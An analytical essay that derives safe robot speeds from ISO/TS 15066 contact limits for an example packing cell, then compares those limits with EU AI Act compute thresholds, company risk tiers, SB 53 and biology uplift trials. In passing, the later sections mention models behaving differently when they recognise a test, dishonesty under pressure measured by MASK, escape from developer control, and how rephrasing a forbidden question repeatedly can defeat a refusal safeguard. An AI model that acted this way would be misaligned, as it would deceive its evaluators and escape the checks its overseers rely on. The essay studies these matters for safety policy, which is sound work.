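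## One robot cell tested: from a force limit to a permitted speed

A contact limit restricts the force on a person's body, but an integrator programs the robot's speed. The integrator therefore uses a short formula to estimate a speed that keeps the force within the limit, then measures the forces in the finished cell. In published tests, the predicted and measured forces have differed by more than 100 newtons, a large error when the limit for a clamped hand is 140 newtons.

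In an invented but ordinary packing cell, a robot arm picks boxes of tea off a conveyor and lowers them into a shipping carton on a bench. A worker on the other side of the bench folds new cartons and carries the full ones away. The arm's moving parts weigh 18 kilograms, and the gripper and one box of tea together weigh 2 kilograms. The cell has no fence, so the integrator has to keep every likely contact below the limits.

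### Which contacts to expect

The arm's maker cannot do this work once for all its customers. Matthias and Reisinger point out in *Example Application of ISO/TS 15066 to a Collaborative Assembly Scenario* that the law requires a risk assessment for every installed system and every relevant use of it.

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) lists situations an integrator should normally assume: workers reach into the robot's area, on purpose or by reflex, or lean over to watch, clear a fault or pick up something that has fallen, and the arm, tool or workpiece may bump into them. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) notes that the tool or payload is often more dangerous than the robot itself. In the packing cell, the gripper has thin metal fingers and the boxes have corners.

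The integrator then looks up the force and pressure limits for each contact.

| Foreseeable contact | Body part | Type | Force limit (N) | Peak pressure limit (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worker reaches for a carton as the arm swings across | Back of the weaker hand | Impact | 280 | 380 |
| The worker straightens a flap as the arm lowers a box | Back of the weaker hand | Clamping | 140 | 190 |
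| The worker leans in to watch as the arm swings across | Breastbone | Impact | 280 | 240 |
| The worker bends down for a fallen box | Head | Impact | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The last contact requires a change of layout, such as a safety-rated boundary that keeps the arm well back from the worker's edge of the bench. If some risk to the head remains, DGUV wants the integrator to measure it and reduce it to a minimum, and rules out any contact with the eyes or larynx. It accepts clamping only for the arms and hands, so the worker needs enough space behind them that the robot can't pin their chest against a wall. Anyone who gets stuck must have a way to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes.

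### The two-mass model

ISO/TS 15066 supplies the formula for the estimate. It treats the robot and the body part as two blocks that meet head-on, with a spring between them to represent soft tissue. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* sets out the derivation step by step. The robot has an effective mass m_R and arrives at speed v, while the body part has an effective mass m_H and is at rest. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. Compression is greatest when both move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m_R·v / (m_R + m_H). At that moment the two blocks have less kinetic energy than the robot brought with it, and the spring holds the difference:

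energy in the spring = ½μv², where μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

The quantity μ, the reduced mass, is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives the permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

The effective mass of a body part includes all the mass involved in the collision. An average man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but the specification uses 2 kilograms because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh counts as 75 kilograms, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull a leg away. The specification calculates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the payload, which for the packing arm is 9 + 2 = 11 kilograms.

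The other values come from the specification's table of body regions, which Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce. Hands and fingers have a clamping limit of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. The chest has the same force limit, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. DGUV lists the same forces and stiffnesses and confirms the doubling for impacts. With stiffness converted to newtons per metre, the two impacts in the packing cell work out as follows:

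hand: μ = 1 / (1/0.6 + 1/11) = 0.569 kg, so v = 280 / √(0.569 × 75,000) ≈ 1.36 m/s

chest: μ = 1 / (1/40 + 1/11) = 8.63 kg, so v = 280 / √(8.63 × 25,000) ≈ 0.60 m/s

The robot is allowed to hit a hand more than twice as fast as a chest because a free hand is light and the robot pushes it out of the way. At 1.36 metres per second the packing arm carries about 10 joules, but only about half a joule goes into squeezing the hand. A chest hardly moves, so at 0.60 metres per second it absorbs nearly 1.6 of the arm's 2 joules.

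The arm could hit either the hand or the chest as it swings across the bench, so the lower speed applies. This limit is on the relative speed of the robot and the person, so a worker who leans in at 0.2 metres per second uses up a third of it. The permitted speed also depends heavily on keeping the head out of reach. With the specification's values for the face (65 newtons, 75 newtons per millimetre and 4.4 kilograms), the same arm would be limited to about 0.13 metres per second.

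Researchers disagree about whether the formula is too cautious. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the resulting speed limit "severely conservative", partly because the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part do not bounce apart. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* argues convincingly that the derivation needs no assumption about bouncing, because the force peaks when the spring is most compressed, before any bounce.

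The other complaint, about the robot's mass, is better founded. How heavy an arm feels in a collision depends on its posture and the direction of the blow, but "half the moving mass" ignores both. The fixed value is usually too high, which makes the robot slower than necessary, but in some postures it is too low, which makes the calculated speed unsafe.

### One hand, four permitted speeds

The worker's hand under a descending box is a harder case. If the hand lies flat on the bottom of the carton, it cannot recoil, and all the robot's kinetic energy goes into the tissue. This is equivalent to giving the hand an infinite mass in the formula, so μ is the robot's 11 kilograms. The permitted speed is then 140 / √(11 × 75,000), or about 0.15 metres per second.

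According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the specification halves the force limit for clamping but leaves the masses unchanged. An integrator who follows it literally gets a permitted speed of 0.68 metres per second. At that speed, the force in the trapped-hand model is about 616 newtons, more than four times the limit.

The definitions add to the confusion. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, compared two passages in the specification. An early one distinguishes clamping from impact by whether the body part can recoil. A later one adds the duration of the contact. Many modern arms spring back as soon as they detect a collision, so a hand may be unable to recoil and still be under pressure for only a fraction of a second. Such a contact fits neither definition in the later passage. An integrator could defend any of four speeds for the packing arm:

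| How the integrator treats the contact | Force limit (N) | Mass of the hand (kg) | Calculated speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, using the standard hand mass | 280 | 0.6 | 1.36 |
| Lasting, using the standard hand mass | 140 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Short, hand unable to recoil | 280 | infinite | 0.31 |
| Lasting, hand unable to recoil | 140 | infinite | 0.15 |

Kirschner and colleagues found a similar spread for a real robot. For the UR10e, a cobot with an effective mass of 10.87 kilograms, they list 1.25 metres per second if the assessor uses the standard hand mass and 0.28 metres per second if the assessor assumes that the hand cannot move. Both speeds are a little below what the formula alone gives. The team worked through these interpretations itself and did not ask several assessors to judge the same cell, so the spread shows how far professionals could disagree but doesn't measure how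 often they do. At least one of the laxer interpretations was published, though. A white paper from TÜV Austria, a testing organisation, described impact contact as lasting at most half a second, after which the person can withdraw.

DGUV resolves this sensibly by applying both limits to a trapped hand. The first peak must stay below the impact limit, and the force that remains afterwards must stay below the clamping limit. This fits the physics, because a given force squeezes the tissue just as hard whether or not the hand can move away, though a higher limit could be justified if the force is brief.

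The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 Part 2 may not have solved this problem. Kirschner and colleagues saw a 2020 draft that moved the definitions into footnotes and gave more detail on measuring contact forces. They thought it still failed to separate the cases properly. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Annex M of the 2025 edition adopted the core methods for both types of contact unchanged.

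### The measuring device

To find out which of these speeds is safe, the integrator puts an instrument where the worker's hand would be. The device that DGUV describes consists of a force sensor, a spring roughly as stiff as the body part, a rubber pad and a pressure-sensitive film. The spring's stiffness is 75 newtons per millimetre for a hand and 25 for a chest, the same values as in the formula. Because a collision is brief, the electronics should record at least 1,000 readings per second.

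The integrator checks force and pressure separately, and the cell fails if either exceeds its limit. A padded surface may put very little pressure on the skin, but a blow from it can still overload deeper tissue or knock the worker over. According to DGUV's notes, the pressure limits are based on the onset of pain and the force limits on the onset of very slight injury.

Because force has a separate limit, doubling the contact area can allow twice the speed only while pressure is the stricter of the two limits. This is a reason to be wary of *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, which concludes that doubling the area would allow twice the speed. The review treats the force limits as pressure limits multiplied by a contact area of at most 1 square centimetre.

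The test method is in ISO/PAS 5672, which ISO published in November 2023 as a "publicly available specification", a type of document it can issue faster than a full standard. It covers the characteristics and calibration of the measuring device, the preparation and execution of a test, the analysis of the readings and the contents of the report. One of its worked examples is a pick-and-place job much like the packing cell. According to ISO's summary of its scope, the specification does not require a particular design of device or explain how to identify contact hazards. An integrator who overlooked the worker's habit of straightening flaps could therefore follow the method correctly without testing that contact.

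For clamping, the device is fixed in place because a clamped hand can't move either. Free impacts are harder to measure, because a real hand would recoil and a fixed device does not. ISO describes two solutions, a measuring unit that can move or a fixed device whose readings the tester converts. The two-mass model gives a rough estimate of the correction. If the packing arm hit a fixed device at 1.36 metres per second, the model predicts a force of more than 1,200 newtons, instead of 280 for a hand that can recoil. For the chest, a fixed device would read only about 13% too high, because a chest hardly recoils.

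The choice of spring also affects the measured force, though DGUV reported in 2017 that the difference was slight. It suggested that the 75-newton spring might be enough for every body part if the head and neck were out of reach. IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022) instead recommends at least two measurements, one with a hard device and one with a soft one, because many robots behave as if they were heavier when they hit something soft.

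IFA adjusts each limit so that the device absorbs as much energy as the body part could. It counts only the energy absorbed after the force reaches the level at which the robot detects the collision, normally 50 newtons. In its example, which uses the newer Fraunhofer data, the limit for the back of the hand is 250 newtons on the harder device, pad included. By the same rule, a hand limit on the softer device would be about 170 newtons. A reading of 200 newtons could therefore pass on the harder device and fail on the softer one. Fraunhofer IFF, the Magdeburg institute that ran the later pain tests, warns that revising the standard to adopt its new limits while keeping the old stiffness values would produce wrong test results and could endanger workers.

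### How far calculation and measurement diverge

Kirschner and colleagues ran four commercial robot arms into a fixed measuring device, at one point fairly close to the robot's base and at another farther out. They set each arm to the speed the formula gave for a force limit of 280 newtons and a hand that cannot recoil. If the formula were right, every reading would have been close to 280 newtons.

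| Robot | Speed (m/s) | Force at the nearer point (N) | Force at the farther point (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots UR10e | 0.28 | 316 | 230 |
| Franka Emika | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 |
| Techman TM5 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 |

All four arms exceeded the limit at the nearer point. The Techman result was the most surprising because the team didn't know the mass of the arm's moving parts and used the mass of the whole robot instead, which should have made the calculated speed lower than necessary. The team did not test the much higher speeds calculated from the standard hand mass because it expected forces above the 500 newtons its device could take.

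A better estimate of the robot's mass led to a less safe speed. For the Franka arm, the team calculated the effective mass in the actual posture, which came to 2.9 kilograms instead of 5.54. This raised the permitted speed to 0.55 metres per second, and the measured forces rose to 413 and 347 newtons. The cruder estimate had given a safer speed because its error happened to offset others. The mass formula leaves out how sensitive the arm's collision detection is and how quickly the arm brakes, and manufacturers rarely publish either.

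The same team concludes that for a worker's back, the formula usually overstates the force by more than 100 newtons and slows the robot unnecessarily. That finding looks weaker. For the Franka arm, the formula allows about 1.0 metre per second at the back's impact limit of 420 newtons, but the listed test speed is 0.63 metres per second. At that speed the formula predicts about 260 newtons, and the device recorded 300 and 237. The prediction was therefore much closer to the measurements than a comparison with 420 newtons suggests.

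*3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) reports 934 measurements with a UR10e and a smaller KUKA arm. Each arm moved straight down onto a device on a table at 0.20 to 0.40 metres per second. Force could vary by more than 100% within one robot's working area, depending on the distance from the robot's base and the height above the table. It was greatest low down and close to the base.

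The team fitted an equation to these measurements. For the UR10e at 0.30 metres per second and a height of 14 centimetres, it gives about 450 newtons at 61 centimetres from the base and about 270 at 89 centimetres. The standard's formula, assuming the hand can't recoil, gives 318 newtons in both places. That is too low at the nearer point and too high at the farther one, so an integrator can't fix it with a single correction factor. A factor large enough for the nearer point would make the robot needlessly slow at the farther one.

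After the blow, the UR10e bounced back at once, while the KUKA arm kept pressing and oscillated for a while. Svarny and colleagues argue that the UR10e therefore never clamped the hand and should get the higher limit of 280 newtons. At a point 80 centimetres out and 40 centimetres up, that limit would allow 0.36 metres per second, nearly three times the 0.13 that the formula gives for clamping. The argument is reasonable as long as the bounce is reliable. If the bounce depends on an ordinary software feature that may fail or be switched off, it shouldn't justify a higher limit.

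Measurements therefore take precedence over calculations, which still provide a starting point. A measurement includes the real posture, gripper and controller reaction. It is also the only practical way to find the pressure under an edge, which the formula doesn't calculate. The accident insurers would like simulation to replace measurement eventually, but in 2017 DGUV wrote that no suitable tools existed yet. Svarny and colleagues' map is a step in that direction, though it still has to be built from measurements on the robot in question. Fitting it took only 27 combinations of position and speed per setting, and on the remaining test points it underestimated the force by at most 4% for the UR10e and 10% for the KUKA arm.

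### Adjusting and signing off the packing cell

The integrator of the packing cell now fixes the device to the bottom of the carton, at the spot closest to the robot's base. The test may rely only on limits that count as safety functions, so the integrator either switches off any other speed or force limits or assumes the worst case. A low speed set in the packing program doesn't count unless a safety-rated speed limit enforces it.

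Suppose that at 0.25 metres per second the device records an initial peak force of 320 newtons, followed by a steady force of 90 newtons. The peak pressure under one of the gripper's metal fingers is 600 newtons per square centimetre. The steady force is acceptable, but both peaks exceed the impact limits for a hand, which are 280 newtons and 380 newtons per square centimetre. In the two-mass model, force rises in proportion to speed, so slowing the robot to 0.20 metres per second should reduce the peak force to about 256 newtons. The peak pressure would probably still be well above its limit.

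At this point DGUV recommends changing the design, for example with larger surfaces, padding or a more elastic gripper. The integrator rounds the fingers, adds a rubber pad and repeats all the measurements, including lasting pressure, because the pad affects force as well as pressure. If all the readings now pass, the arm may descend at 0.20 metres per second. Compared with 0.60, this adds a third of a second to the last 10 centimetres of every descent, or about 17 minutes over a shift of 3,000 boxes. A firm that finds this too slow could redesign the carton station so that no hand fits under the box, which is the preferred solution under the standards.

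The swing across the bench needs its own test for the hand and the chest. Kirschner and colleagues timed such testing at about 0.87 hours for one contact point and one body part, with around six trials to find the right speed. Three contact points and two body parts would take 5.2 hours, excluding pressure measurements and changes to the path. They argue that this makes frequently changed cells uneconomical, and they propose force maps as a quicker starting point. One of them, Haddadin, disclosed a shareholding in Franka Emika, which sells robots for such cells, but the timings seem plausible.

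Some firms hire a laboratory to take the measurements. The Danish Technological Institute's *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots* advertises visits in which a specialist works with the customer to identify the most critical contact points, then tests the robot, tool and workpiece together. The customer gets a report of the readings for its technical file. The integrator must give the user the force and pressure limits for each expected contact, regardless of who takes the measurements.

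The safety settings need as much care as the measurements. IFA reports that in earlier studies many applications exceeded the limits unnecessarily because of incorrectly set safety parameters. The integrator therefore records the tested speed with the measurements and tells the people who operate the machine what that speed is.

A pass applies only to this gripper, these boxes, this path and these speeds, at the points where the integrator measured. Svarny and colleagues do not expect their results to hold for other robots, or even for the same robot with a different posture, direction of movement or point of contact. The test therefore does not show whether the arm is safe in general, and another factory that bought the same arm to handle sheet metal could not get a safe speed from the packing cell's report. An evaluation of a general-purpose AI model, by contrast, assesses the model in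 general, usually before anyone has settled what it will do.

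## Compute thresholds and risk tiers compared with contact limits

EU law first sorts AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, which is known before anyone tests them. This is measured in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication on a chip. Other measures matter later. Companies define risk tiers, which are levels of capability or risk that determine which safeguards a model needs or whether its release is acceptable. A Californian law uses numbers of deaths and dollar amounts. None of these measures works quite like the 140-newton force limit that protects a clamped hand.

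### Training compute

In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Developers typically use about that much computation for a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and a large body of data. A common rule of thumb gives the relation:

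training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

10^23 operations are enough to train a model with a billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The Commission adds that its criterion is "not an absolute rule", so the category may exclude a narrow model that exceeds this figure and include a versatile one trained with less compute.

The AI Act itself sets the threshold for presumed systemic risk at 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is less capable than expected for the computation used, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must adjust the threshold as the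 technology changes.

These thresholds resemble the 80-watt cap of 2006 more than any contact limit, because they describe the machine rather than its effect on a person. Power is at least physically linked to the impact of a collision, since it is force multiplied by speed, but training compute has no such link to any particular harm. By the rule of thumb, 10^25 operations could train a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens or one with 400 billion parameters on 4 trillion, and the tokens could come from court records or virology journals.

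Compute is an imperfect guide even to general capability. xAI's safety policy, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), warns about distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the recorded reasoning of a stronger one. It describes this as "highly effective in quickly reproducing advanced capabilities" with far less computation. If so, two similarly capable models can fall on opposite sides of a compute threshold. What a model can do also depends on the software around it and on how much computation it uses while answering.

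Another gap concerns specialised biological models such as ESM3, a large model that designs proteins and so fits poorly with a test that looks for language, images and video. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* points out that this contradicts the Act's own criteria for systemic risk, which explicitly mention models that work with biological sequences. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared ESM3's abilities with the steps that lead to a biological harm. They find the Act's wording ambiguous but conclude that providers of such models ought to have the systemic-risk duties. They seem right on the substance, because the guidelines pick out models that resemble chatbots, and a model that designs proteins can be dangerous without that resemblance.

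Compute is still a good way to sort models with little effort. A developer knows the figure while planning the training run, months before it has a model to test. Using compute also spares small firms an expensive assessment, and poor test performance does not lower the figure. Sorting errors are tolerable as long as the threshold decides only who has to look more closely, which is also how ISO uses its ceilings for Class I robots. A model trained with 11 × 10^24 operations is not necessarily more dangerous than one trained with 9 × 10^24. The Act allows for this by letting providers contest the presumption and letting the Commission designate models below the threshold.

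### How the Code of Practice uses risk tiers

Once a model counts as posing systemic risk, the provider has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, sets out a procedure for deciding. The provider first writes a framework with risk tiers. Each tier must be measurable and describe what a model can do, though the provider may add other measures, such as the model's tendency to deceive. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. The framework also lists the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when the provider's models will reach the next tier.

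Providers must use tiers for four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For any other systemic risk, they may choose a different kind of criterion if tiers do not suit that risk.

The provider then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Code accepts either a range of percentages and euros or a single word such as "moderate". When the provider compares the result with its tiers, it must leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the test, the test missed some of the model's capabilities, or users get around the safeguards. The Code does not say how large the margin should be. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

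Robot integrators follow a similar order of work, but they look up the limit in a table, while AI providers set their own. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, says it is critical that providers fix their criteria in advance, so that they can't relax them just before a launch. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* agrees, and adds that companies have typically compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk. This is like recording a robot arm's top speed but not the force on a person's hand. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggests that tiers could instead classify systems by the harm they are expected to cause. Such tiers would be closer to contact limits, provided that someone could estimate the harm.

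### Three companies' tiers

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this kind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI issued new versions in 2026, and their criteria for biological risk differ in type as well as strictness.

| Framework | Criterion for biological risk | Point of comparison | How the company decides |
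|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 (tier 2 of 3) | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 | Test results, then an overall judgement |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using weapons of catastrophic potential | None given | Analysis and argument, with no deciding test named in advance |
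| xAI, December 2025 | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries | None needed | Score on an internal set of queries |
| xAI, June 2026 | Mentions tiers but does not set them out | None given | Test results, then an overall judgement |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, has three risk tiers for each of CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control. In cyber offence, a tier 1 model offers little beyond public resources or known methods of attack. A tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A tier 3 model with tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a one-line goal.

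OpenAI describes its tests as proxies for these tiers. When a high score suggests that a model may have reached a tier, the company consults experts and other evidence before making a "holistic judgment". If it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it. This is a sensible safety margin for a field without reliable units, because uncertainty leads to more safeguards. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI has no tiers and calls its approach exploratory. That appears to fall short of the Code, which requires tiers for this risk. But OpenAI may be right that monitoring after release works better for manipulation than testing before release.

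The 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that the company can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The policy once called for a sixfold buffer between a model's current level and the next threshold, but Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support it. Anthropic also admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer.

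Anthropic puts numbers on one threshold, for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If the effective scale of models normally grew 9-fold each year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled pace. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". According to Anthropic's version history, the company had judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

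The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become less definite. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, the policy has separated the company's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This argument has some merit, but a robot maker cannot justify exceeding a force limit on the grounds that a competitor's robot is faster.

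xAI came closest to copying the form of a contact limit. Its December 2025 framework set two conditions for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The second limit was very lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. In its Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published earlier that month, the non-profit had already credited an earlier version of the framework with quantitative thresholds but criticised it for covering few risks and for not specifying what a breach would lead to.

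xAI had planned to add more thresholds. Instead, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, contains neither limit. It mentions risk tiers and safety margins without setting them out, and two consecutive sentences on accepting the remaining risk match OpenAI's framework of a month earlier word for word. One of them refers to "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", which OpenAI's document contains and xAI's does not. A fuller version may exist, because the Code has companies give the AI Office an unredacted framework and publish only a summary.

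Losing the numbers matters, even though they were poor, because outsiders could have tested and corrected a limit of 1 in 20, as researchers did with ISO's provisional force limits. They cannot check an unpublished tier.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

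Unlike training compute, these figures concern harm to people. They are closest to the German insurers' definition of tolerable harm, which the insurers then translated into limits on force and pressure. SB 53 sets no similar limits, such as a permitted probability or a test result corresponding to 50 casualties. One of its central requirements is that developers publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explains in presenting its own. The figure therefore identifies which risks a developer must plan for, but doesn't show whether a model is safe enough to release.

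Because the definition requires a "single incident", it would not cover a model that contributed to one death in each of a thousand separate incidents, while a robot's contact limit applies to every contact, however small. OpenAI's framework gives "greater than 50 fatalities" as one example of severe harm, but the statute also counts serious injuries. The difference may be only loose drafting, but an attack that killed 20 people and maimed 100 would meet the statute's threshold and not OpenAI's version of it.

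### Trials with novices

The nearest AI counterpart to the pain studies is an experiment in which people attempt the same dangerous or near-dangerous task, some with a model and some without. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless type of virus common in gene therapy.

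The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that ran without their usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI models. Participants received safety training but no instruction in technique, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used a model.

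Four people with access to the models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The trial found no sign that the models helped novices finish, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, according to a standard formula.

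People with models seemed to make more partial progress. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raise success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

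Models made a far larger difference on tasks at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without models on three of the four problem sets those experts had attempted.

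Both results can be true, since a model can explain a procedure without giving anyone the manual skill to carry it out. The laboratory trial deserves more weight on whether a novice could actually make something, because it is closer to the harm. But it tested models from mid-2025, which their makers have since replaced. It also took a lot of effort for little data, with eight weeks of work by 153 people producing nine successes. The Mainz pain study got thousands of readings because each press on the skin was short and produced a number.

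### Why the trials do not yield a limit

A newton is the same in every laboratory, but "uplift", the advantage a model gives, depends on what researchers compare the model with. Suppose novices complete a task 10% of the time with a model, 6% with today's internet and 2% with the tools of 2021. The uplift is then a factor of 1.7 compared with today's internet, or 5 compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Hong and colleagues used the internet of 2025 without AI models. The same model could therefore exceed one company's threshold and stay below another's, even if both companies measured perfectly.

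*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI in October 2026, confirms that this is a practical problem for the regulator. It finds that biological evaluations are hard to compare across providers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It recommends that providers report uplift in a standard format and link each capability threshold to a named response. A common format would let regulators tell which of two models gives more uplift, but not how much uplift is too much.

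The contact limits also depend on a stable relation between dose and harm. In the two-mass model, a robot that moves twice as fast hits with twice the force, and human skin changes little from one decade to the next. Researchers have not found a comparable dose for AI. Among the participants in Hong and colleagues' study who had models, heavier use did not clearly predict success in the cell-culture task. Zhang found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so a model's effect depends on how well people draw out its abilities, and users may get better at that. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, as xAI acknowledges, whereas a robot arm presses as hard on a force sensor as on a hand.

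An integrator can list the likely contacts in one robot cell, and the pain studies tested a few dozen points across the body. xAI, by contrast, writes that its models have too many applications, growing too quickly, to anticipate in full. A list is more manageable for a single type of harm. xAI worked with outside specialists to identify steps toward a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting around controls on supplies, and it blocks detailed help with those steps. Such a list can cover the known routes to one disaster, but not every way a general-purpose model might hurt someone.

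The largest difference is that some people want the AI model to do harm. Workers misuse robots, and integrators must allow for foreseeable misuse, but hardly anyone spends weeks looking for a way to make a cobot injure someone. Under xAI's limit of 1 in 20, if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, a person who kept rephrasing a forbidden question would have about a 50% chance of success after 14 attempts and a 90% chance after 45. The attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from refusals may do better. A 5% failure rate therefore indicates how long a safeguard is likely to last against an attacker, rather than how often it fails by accident, as it would in a factory.

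### The case for numbers

None of this makes quantitative work on AI risk pointless. The Code already calls for risk modelling, in which the provider breaks a scenario into parts and estimates each one. For a weapon made by novices, a very simple model would be:

added harm per year = attempts × chance of success without AI × (uplift − 1) × harm per success

The laboratory trial directly informs only one factor, uplift. Its plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 would put the change in expected harm between a fall of 26% and a rise of 162%. Estimates of the number of attempts and the harm per success must come from history, intelligence and expert opinion, and may be wrong by much more. The modeller also can't simply multiply uplift along a chain of tasks. Hong and colleagues estimate an uplift of only about 1.3 for completing all three core tasks, whereas multiplying an uplift of 1.4 across three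 tasks would give an almost threefold gain.

Even so, filling in the formula can show people why they disagree, which a tier defined in words may not. Two people who disagree about whether help for novices is "meaningful" may discover that they agree about the model and disagree about how many people would try. Nuclear engineers make decisions from calculations of this kind without testing a meltdown, but they have long records of how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have few such records, so for now their estimates are better suited to comparing safeguards than to proving that a release is safe.

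Some companies say they already make such estimates. OpenAI estimates severity and probability for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, and Anthropic says it quantifies risk across its deployed models in regular Risk Reports. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta was the only company whose thresholds were based on outcomes, but thought Meta's trigger for safeguards was too high.

Repeatable limits look most feasible where the test closely resembles the harm. A cyberattack on a copy of a company network uses much the same software and skills as an attack on the real one, so an evaluator can count break-ins much as an integrator records force. Safeguard strength also looks suitable for such limits. An independent laboratory could put the same confidential restricted questions to every provider's model and publish the share each model answers. To account for determined attackers,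 the laboratory could also report how many hours a skilled team needs to get past the safeguard. Testing organisations already rate safes by how many minutes they withstand an expert with specified tools.

A limit of this kind would cover one safeguard against one type of misuse. It would still be useful, just as the pressure limit for a fingertip is, even though that limit doesn't apply to a blow to the chest.

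### Who chooses the numbers

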